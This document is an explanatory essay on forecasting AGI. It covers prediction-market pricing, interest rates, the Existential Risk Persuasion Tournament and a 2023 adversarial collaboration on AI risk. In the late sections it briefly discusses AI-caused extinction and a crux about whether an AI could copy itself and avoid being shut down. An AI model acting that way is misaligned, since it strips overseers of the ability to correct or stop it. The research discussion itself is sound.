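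Waiting also discourages buyers of "Yes". If a trader gives AGI a 30% chance and could earn 4% a year elsewhere for three years, she will pay at most 27 cents for "Yes" and 62 cents for "No", so she has no reason to trade when "Yes" is priced between 27 and 38 cents. The lost interest therefore keeps very low prices too high and very high prices too low, and it lets prices in the middle drift. "Yes" buyers have a small advantage because the exchange may pay them as soon as a company announces AGI, while "No" buyers have to wait for the deadline.

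An exchange can remove most of this cost by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. Kalshi initially paid 4.05%. In November 2026, it was paying 3.50% on cash and open positions, and it valued positions at the last traded price. Only users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. If the trader can get 4% elsewhere, earning 3.50% on Kalshi lowers her three-year threshold from 11 cents to about 1.5 cents. Two-year US government bonds were paying 4.84% on 19 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investor site. If she could get that rate instead, the threshold would be about 4 cents.

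Polymarket pays 4%, but in March 2026 it did so on only 13 events, all of them political, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine. A skeptic who bet against AGI there therefore earned nothing on the stake while waiting. The brokerage Interactive Brokers paid 3.13% on the market value of forecast contracts in July.

In June 2026, Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement of AGI by the end of the year was about 12 cents, or 12%. With less than seven months left, the wait for a payout could explain only about 2 cents of that price. A trader certain of "No" could have bought it at about 88 cents and made almost 14%.

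Forgone interest matters more on longer contracts. In April, Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 was 44 cents. A trader who received no interest on the position and could earn 4% elsewhere had no reason to trade if his own probability was between 35% and 51%. The interest Kalshi pays narrows that range to roughly 43% to 45%.

### Thin trading and unclear outcomes

A skeptic who bought "No" at 88 cents would have made 14% in seven months if the bet won, but only $9,139 worth was on offer at that price. Buying all of it would have yielded a profit of about $1,200, and the skeptic would have had to study the rules and accept the risk that a careless remark by an OpenAI executive might settle the market as "Yes". Professional traders have better uses for their time, so a few amateurs can set the price in such a market and nobody has enough incentive to correct it.

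The displayed price may not be one at which anyone can trade. The *bid* is the most that any buyer is offering, and the *ask* is the least that any seller will accept. In an example from a guide to Polymarket, the bid is 40 cents, the ask is 60 and the midpoint is 50. A reader would take the midpoint as a 50% chance, but traders who think the chance is 42% or 58% can't expect to profit by accepting either offer. If a site shows the last trade instead, the price can jump from 40 to 60 cents when a seller accepts the bid and then a buyer accepts the ask, even if nobody has changed their mind.

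Exchanges pay traders to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* required participants to keep offers open in designated contracts during specified hours. Polymarket pays people daily for posting offers close to the midpoint, with a separate budget for each market it chooses to support. These payments make trading cheaper, but they don't give anyone a reason to research AGI.

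Traders also have to allow for an unclear outcome. In a filing with the US regulator, Kalshi said that if it can't determine whether a contract's condition has been met, it will decide on a "fair payout allocation" between the two sides. Suppose a trader sees a 10% chance of this, which doesn't seem high for an event as hard to define as AGI, and expects an even split. If he otherwise puts the chance of "Yes" at 5%, the contract is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 cents to him, although his probability of a clear "Yes" is only 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. The possibility of an even split pulls the price toward 50 cents.

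### What a dollar is worth after AGI

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but expects it to make her so rich that an extra dollar would matter to her only a fifth as much as it would without AGI. A "Yes" contract is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to her, and a "No" contract is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Since the two together cost a dollar, she will pay only 0.1/0.6, or about 17 cents, for "Yes". A market could therefore price AGI at 17% even if every trader gave it a 50% chance.

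Somebody who expects AGI to take his job has the opposite problem. If a dollar would then matter to him twice as much, he will pay up to 67 cents for the same contract at the same 50% probability. He is buying insurance, and people routinely pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applies this reasoning to AI company shares, which cost more in his model because investors use them to protect themselves against losing out to AI. (An AI system generated the paper, apart from a preface, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.)

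In the extreme case, the payout is worth nothing. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that this would be true after human extinction, and perhaps also in an economy where everybody can have whatever they want. Traders have no reason to count such outcomes when they decide what to pay. Suppose they give AGI a 40% chance, which includes a 10% chance that everyone dies before the exchange pays. That leaves a 30% chance that AGI arrives and money is still useful, and a 60% chance that AGI doesn't arrive, so "Yes" costs 30/90 of a dollar, or about 33 cents, rather than 40.

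These effects are probably mild for current contracts, because Kalshi and Polymarket can pay out soon after a company's announcement, when money will presumably still buy about what it does now. They would matter much more for a contract on an economic explosion or a catastrophe. The direction of the error depends on whether the market has more people like the first trader or the second, so readers can't simply correct for it.

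### The argument from interest rates

If AGI would change the value of money, expectations of AGI should show up in the bond market, which is far larger than any prediction market. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI, which it defines as AI that either raises world growth to more than 30% a year or kills everybody.

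People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save. This leaves less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest rates. The standard formula is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

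The paper's evidence linking real interest rates to growth comes mainly from inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or more. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the graphs contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. The paper adds data from 89 countries and finds that real rates also rise with *expected* growth.

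The evidence on extinction can only be indirect. In an earlier online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings show that individuals invest less when they expect to die young, but not how bond markets price the risk of extinction.

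The essay also turns AI forecasts into interest rates. Without any chance of transformative AI, its model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. The other results are increases over that figure:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

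The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within a decade or investors were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who believed investors were wrong could bet against long-term bonds, and Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government debt alone.

Rates have risen since then. In a March 2026 podcast interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% but still thought investors weren't expecting an AI transformation soon. The rate touched 2.91% in July, which Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, linked to fears of inflation and new government debt. By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to a later article in the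 *US-Anleihen* series.

That is a rise of 1.6 points since the end of 2022. If expectations of transformative AI caused all of it, the model would imply a 20% to 45% chance of such AI arriving within about twenty years. But there are more ordinary explanations. The German article emphasizes the Federal Reserve's expected rate increases, while Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) points to government debt and technology companies' heavy borrowing to fund AI projects. AI can therefore push up rates through borrowing even if no investor expects 30% growth.

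### Replies to the interest-rate argument

Some economists doubt that transformative AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) reproduces Nicholas Decker's argument that if AI leads to much better things to buy, a dollar could bring more satisfaction in the future than it does today, so people would want to save more. For example, someone who expects a cure for aging in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it.

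A second objection is that AGI could lower interest rates on safe assets if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and so save more. In an economic model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They replied that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, and that the whole economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting, though this last argument is weaker for 11% growth.

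Andrews and Farboodi examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases that coincided with the Metaculus forecast for general AI moving to an earlier date. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

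Under the simplest economic model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Both seem odd. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI growth makes government debt safer, but they can't tell from their data which is right. The overall result is also somewhat fragile. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, it is significant at the 5% level in their main test for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for windows of 30.

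Investors also might not correct a mistaken rate, because a bet against bonds pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still a market. If an AI system killed everyone overnight, a trader who had predicted it would receive nothing. Chow and colleagues accept this but note that it requires a very sudden catastrophe with no earlier market reaction. They add that a person who expects extinction can gain even if the rate is never corrected, by borrowing cheaply and spending the money now.

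Real rates are reasonable evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive, widely shared growth in the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about AGI as Metaculus defines it. Many Metaculus users doubt that human-level AI would bring 30% growth even within 15 years. An investor could expect a machine to pass all four tests of the general AI question by 2030 and still see no reason to sell bonds.

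### Play money

Chow and colleagues exclude Manifold and Metaculus from their argument about efficient markets because nobody can get rich by correcting the forecasts on either platform. Manifold's traders compete for a place on the leaderboard, enjoy being right in public, or like arguing about AI. These motives don't depend much on what a dollar will buy after AGI, but they do draw traders to popular questions. AGI is a popular subject, so traders may think more carefully about a play-money market on it than about a real-money contract with $9,000 on offer.

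Even with play money, a trader whose balance is tied up in a 2035 market can't bet it on next month's election, where a good forecaster might double it. Manifold has at times addressed this by lending traders part of their stake back each day, interest-free. If a site lends back 2% a day of whatever is still tied up, the trader gets half the stake back in about five weeks and can bet it elsewhere. These loans make long-dated markets far more attractive, but they also let an overconfident trader build up positions that one bad result can wipe out.

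A Manifold market's creator usually settles it, so traders also have to judge the creator's standards and the chance that the creator will lose interest before the deadline. If they see a 20% chance that the decision will be essentially arbitrary, an event with a 5% probability should trade at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. This moves the price toward 50%, as in a Kalshi dispute, and the effect is likely to be stronger when one volunteer has to remain active on the site for ten years.

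### Which kind of platform is more accurate

Real money seems to matter less for accuracy than economists might expect. In a 2004 study, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. Two years later, Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz found similar results for sports, but the real-money market did better on other events. In the 2022 American midterm elections, Metaculus and Manifold both did better than the real-money sites Polymarket and PredictIt. This result is weaker evidence than the number of races suggests, because a single national swing affected most of them.

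Markets may also be only slightly better than much simpler methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat basic statistical models by 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The article argues that this is more impressive than it sounds, since organizers deliberately keep sports hard to predict. However, a basic football model can use thousands of past games, while AGI has no past cases from which to build a similar model.

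These comparisons cover games, elections and film openings, which are settled within days or months. Over such short periods, the cost of waiting for a payout is negligible, and the money will buy about what it buys today. The comparisons give no direct evidence about which kind of platform is more accurate over several years.

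## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its resolved AI questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some questions would resolve within three years and others not until 2100, so each group's expectations of AGI can be compared with how well it predicted ordinary AI progress. By mid-2025 both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but across all subjects the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters.

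### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters with records from the Good Judgment Project and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. (Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those totals must be the wrong way round, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on extinction from AI.)

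Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams, where the two groups could challenge each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On questions due to resolve by 2030, the institute rewarded accuracy by comparing forecasts with outcomes. It also offered prizes for written arguments, aiming to reward those that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

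### Scoring forecasts for 2100

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A forecaster in 2022, for example, could not be paid that year for being right about 2100. For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

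*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. The organizer splits forecasters with good records into two separate groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median, and pays more for a smaller squared error. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict that group's median by doing the same research.

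The obvious danger of rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer is laziness. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by switching alone, so a lazy consensus can last. But if everyone knows that somebody in the group always does the modeling, even without knowing who, the others can win only by doing the modeling too and answering 500 million.

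The argument depends on everyone who does the work reaching the same answer and expecting the others to reach it too. Private knowledge breaks this condition, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will do better by ignoring that knowledge. Large teams reduce the problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

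Bias is harder to deal with, because someone who thinks the other group is too relaxed about pandemics earns more by predicting that group's answer than by giving her own. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That may be true among superforecasters, but many XPT participants had to predict the answers of a group they disagreed with.

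The best evidence for the method is an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against outcomes, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under ordinary scoring, and both were more accurate than the control group's. But the researchers had to use questions whose answers they could check, so the experiment can't show that the method works for events decades away.

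The XPT also changed the method. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions, so someone who believed 10% and expected everyone else to say 1% could report both numbers without hurting their score. This protected honest dissent, but participants earned nothing directly for improving their own long-run forecasts, which are the ones people quote.

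### When the two groups expected AGI

The tournament left the definition of AGI to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of advanced AI. Participants estimated the probability that, by each date, he would affirm that AGI exists. The table shows the median estimates.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
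| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts in all fields | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be about 127 in 2100. Forecasters who gave a probability of 75% or more for 2100 were presumably forecasting AGI itself and imagining a judge like him. The question is realistic as written for 2030. It depends on what someone says, as the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts do, but Bostrom has no AI product to sell.

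The AI experts' 9% is much less reliable than the superforecasters' 1%. Only five AI experts answered, so their median is one person's answer. The wider group of experts had a median of 3% for 2030. For 2050, the two expert medians are nearly equal, and both are more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

Participants also forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive. Its conditions were close to the Turing test, knowledge exam and programming exam in Metaculus's general AI question, with the Montezuma's Revenge condition from its weak AGI question added. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. The experts' median was 2046, both for the nine AI specialists who answered and for the wider group of experts. The typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance of such a system before 2035.

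Hadshar ranks these conditions between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, since they don't include the model car. The Metaculus median for general AI was 2040 on the day the tournament ended. The superforecasters therefore expected a system to pass an easier test 20 years later than Metaculus users expected one to pass the harder test.

The institute's wording of the question made a large difference. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, which offered no reward for accuracy, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, compared with 20.5% in the tournament for Bostrom judging by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI demandingly, as AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labor or would transform the world just as profoundly. More superforecasters also answered the survey than the tournament question.

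Some answers were inconsistent in ways that definitions can't explain. The survey defined "transformative AI" as world output growing by more than 15% in one year. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. The AI experts gave 15% and 5%. If the same people answered both questions and each of them was consistent, the median for 2100 couldn't be lower than the median for 2070. The label "transformative AI" may have raised the answers by making people think of AI instead of economic statistics.

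Hadshar also put the superforecasters' predictions of computing costs and spending into a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. This gave about a 35% chance by 2070, nine times the figure that superforecasters gave directly. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the superforecasters had not endorsed Cotra's other assumptions and her definition is different. But the gap between them is a good reason not to treat any single XPT figure as the superforecasters' definitive view on AGI.

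### The gap on extinction

The groups disagreed most about the dangers of AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Because 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered, these medians are more reliable than the ones for AGI. Disagreement about timing explains only part of the gap, since superforecasters still gave 1% and AI experts 6% when the follow-up survey asked them to assume AGI by 2070.

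*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of debate. However, the spread of opinion within each group changed. On the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On Bostrom's verdict, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts. With only five experts, one person changing their mind could cause that tripling, but the narrowing among about 30 superforecasters is harder to dismiss.

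Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%. If reciprocal scores measure good judgment about the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

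Hadshar notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and that they were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

The scoring may also have automatically favored low forecasts. Suppose the true median is 1%, people assume others think as they do, and the score counts errors in percentage points. Someone who believes 0.01% then misses by about one point, while someone who believes 20% misses by 19. In the 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

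### What had resolved by 2025

The XPT had 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those 38, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The institute's clearest evidence on AI comes from three benchmarks and a mathematics contest.

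| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

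For the benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% over many questions, because outcomes should fall above the forecaster's median as often as below it. Both groups averaged far less than 50%.

By contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

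Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. That gap would put a typical member of the better group at about the 57th percentile of the worse one. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

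Even so, individual participants were no more accurate than two formulas that use no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both formulas did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a forecast of no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts helps when people make different mistakes, but on AI nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

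### Whether events vindicated the AI experts

The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. How much this favors the experts depends on how correlated the outcomes were. If they were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a ratio of 65. If any system able to win Olympiad gold would also have reached the other three scores, the chance of all four was the chance of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of less than four. The right ratio is probably much closer to the lower one, because similar language models from the same few companies produced these results.

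The gold medal question should also count for less. Participants forecast the year AI would first win gold, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI won early. If AI had taken until 2032, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for expecting a long wait. The benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. Without the medal question, the ratio in the experts' favor is between 3 and 17.

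The climate results are another reason for caution. Climate experts, like AI experts, expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, but the climate experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. These were different people, so their errors don't show that the AI experts were lucky. But if specialists generally overestimate progress in their own field, their forecasts will look good whenever progress is fast. Results from two fields aren't enough to tell whether the AI experts had that bias or real insight into AI.

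The AI experts were also too cautious, giving each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance. They still predicted the next few years of AI better than the superforecasters did. That is a reason to favor the experts on similar questions, but it is far from enough to show that they can predict AI progress accurately.

### What the benchmarks imply about AGI dates

A skeptic could still object that school mathematics and reading tests have little to do with AGI, since a model can do well on them and be unable to complete a month-long project. The tests also overlap little with the tournament's own timeline questions. "Advanced AI" requires broad knowledge of the kind that MMLU tests, but it also requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which is much harder.

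The results have little effect on the AGI forecast if readers use them only to decide which group to trust. Suppose a reader trusted both groups equally in 2022 and so gave a 5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, halfway between the groups' forecasts of 1% and 9%. Multiplying the odds in favor of the experts by four raises this to just over 7%, and multiplying them by 65 raises it to just under 9%. Even complete trust in the experts would raise it only to 9%, their own forecast.

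The error both groups shared matters more, because if the caution that made them underestimate the benchmarks also shaped their AGI forecasts, the right figure for 2030 could be well above 9%. Four outcomes are too few to estimate how far above. Metaculus users' forecasts in October 2026 implied 42%, but they were for a different test and came four years later, so that figure can't be used to correct the 9%.

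Some models of AI progress use AI spending as an input, so it bears more directly on AGI dates than exam scores do. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts for the most expensive AI training run in 2024. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI trends, already put the figure at $60 million in 2023. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year up to 2050 and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch assumed 34% to 91%.

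Epoch's model estimates a date for transformative AI from such figures and the rate at which training methods improve. It gives a median of 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch's own. The model may well be wrong, but under any similar model, a few years of faster growth in spending and research than participants expected would bring their dates forward by much more than a few good exam results would.

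### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. When the institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions, the most accurate quarter's estimates of the risks by 2100 were not consistently higher or lower than the least accurate quarter's. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

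This weakens the case for the low extinction estimates of participants with high reciprocal scores. If those participants gave low estimates because they were better forecasters in general, participants who did well on the resolved questions should also have tended to give low estimates.

This is a weak test, however. With only 38 questions, luck explains much of anyone's score, which makes correlations harder to detect. Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3. The measured correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.15, so the institute could easily miss the relationship. Most of the resolved questions were also not about AI, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

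### The questions due in 2030

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes Bostrom's verdict on whether AGI exists. The superforecasters gave "no" a 99% chance and the AI experts gave it 91%. A "yes" would therefore favor the experts by nine to one, although their figure is one person's answer. Both groups expected a "no", so that result would be weak evidence, and a reader who trusted them equally beforehand would then lean toward the superforecasters by only 52% to 48%.

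Other questions should separate the groups better, including those on US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in the labor force in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies), and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These questions have numerical answers, so a forecast can be slightly or badly wrong, and they track AI's effects outside of tests. If benchmark scores kept rising while the economic figures hardly moved, superforecasters could reasonably claim that they had misjudged the scores but not how much the scores matter.

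The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction from less accurate forecasters.

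## Why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI

In 2022, experts thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as superforecasters did. By spring 2026, in a newer and larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts'. The groups may have differed in 2022 because they used different base rates, knew different amounts about AI or read the questions differently. People who already expected dangerous AI may also have chosen to become AI safety experts. Two later studies partly test these explanations.

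### What each explanation predicts

Superforecasters may disagree with experts about AI because they rely more on base rates, or how often something has happened in comparable past cases. They earned their records on questions where "much the same as before" is usually a good first guess. If this habit explains the gap, the groups should agree on questions with many past cases and disagree about events without precedent. The 2022 tournament fits that pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten, both groups gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They diverged over nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

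Superforecasters may disagree with experts because they know less about AI. If so, the gap should shrink as they learn more. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who worried about AI more than most, gave some support for this in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He said many of his colleagues saw recent progress as another round of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causality, but softened after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causality.

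But McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Superforecasters and experts also made similar forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2030, although the results up to 2025 surprised the experts less.

The 2022 question on AGI left it to Nick Bostrom to decide what counted, so one participant could imagine a good office assistant and another a machine that runs the world. A detailed definition should reduce the effect of these different readings and bring participants' dates closer together.

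Self-selection would produce a gap between the two groups even if experts learned nothing about the future from their work. People who think AGI is near and dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a study that recruits from that field will get forecasts of early dates and high risks. Experts recruited for their general standing in computer science, economics or policy should give forecasts closer to those of superforecasters. The worried experts could still be right, because someone alarmed by good evidence would make the same career choice.

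### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 "skeptical" participants (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" ones, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

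Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused the changes in their forecasts.

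The main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. Most had to resolve by 2030 so that the answers would come in time to be useful. The institute scored each crux by how much people expected the answer to change their own forecasts and by how much closer it was expected to bring the two sides.

An invented example shows why closing the gap is so difficult. Suppose the crux is whether testers will find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030:

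| | Chance of "yes" | Risk forecast after "yes" | Risk forecast after "no" | Risk forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 50% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Skeptic | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06% | about 0.1% |

The gap is now 19.9 points. If the true chance of "yes" is 40%, halfway between their estimates, the concerned participant's forecast will average 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 15% = 19% after the answer is known, and the skeptic's will barely change. The gap shrinks by about one point, or 5%. If both had given "yes" a 50% chance and that was correct, the gap wouldn't have shrunk on average, because neither forecast would be expected to rise or fall. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two people disagree about the likely answer and at least one of them would change their forecast in response to it.

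One of the best cruxes the participants found was about as strong as this example, and the institute expected it to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute couldn't say whether that is a lot, because it knew of no earlier project that had measured AI questions this way. It also noted that a very strong crux is unlikely to exist between people who disagree this much, since they would already disagree less if it did.

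One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theoretical arguments had. Concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. On most other questions, the groups cared about different evidence. The concerned group's top cruxes were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects and many ordinary measures of AI ability didn't matter much to either group.

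The results are evidence against the idea that skeptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. They had spent the equivalent of two full weeks on the subject, and each group could summarize the other's case well. McCluskey had complained that the 2022 tournament spread its debates over 59 questions. This study focused on a single disagreement, and the two groups still reached almost no agreement.

### Agreement about AGI, disagreement about what follows

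The two groups hardly differed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the skeptics' very low estimate of the risk didn't come from doubting that AGI was possible. The groups may still have had different timelines, since one could have expected such AI in 2040 and the other in 2080.

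The two groups disagreed widely about the next step, when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people even after AI could do most cognitive work.

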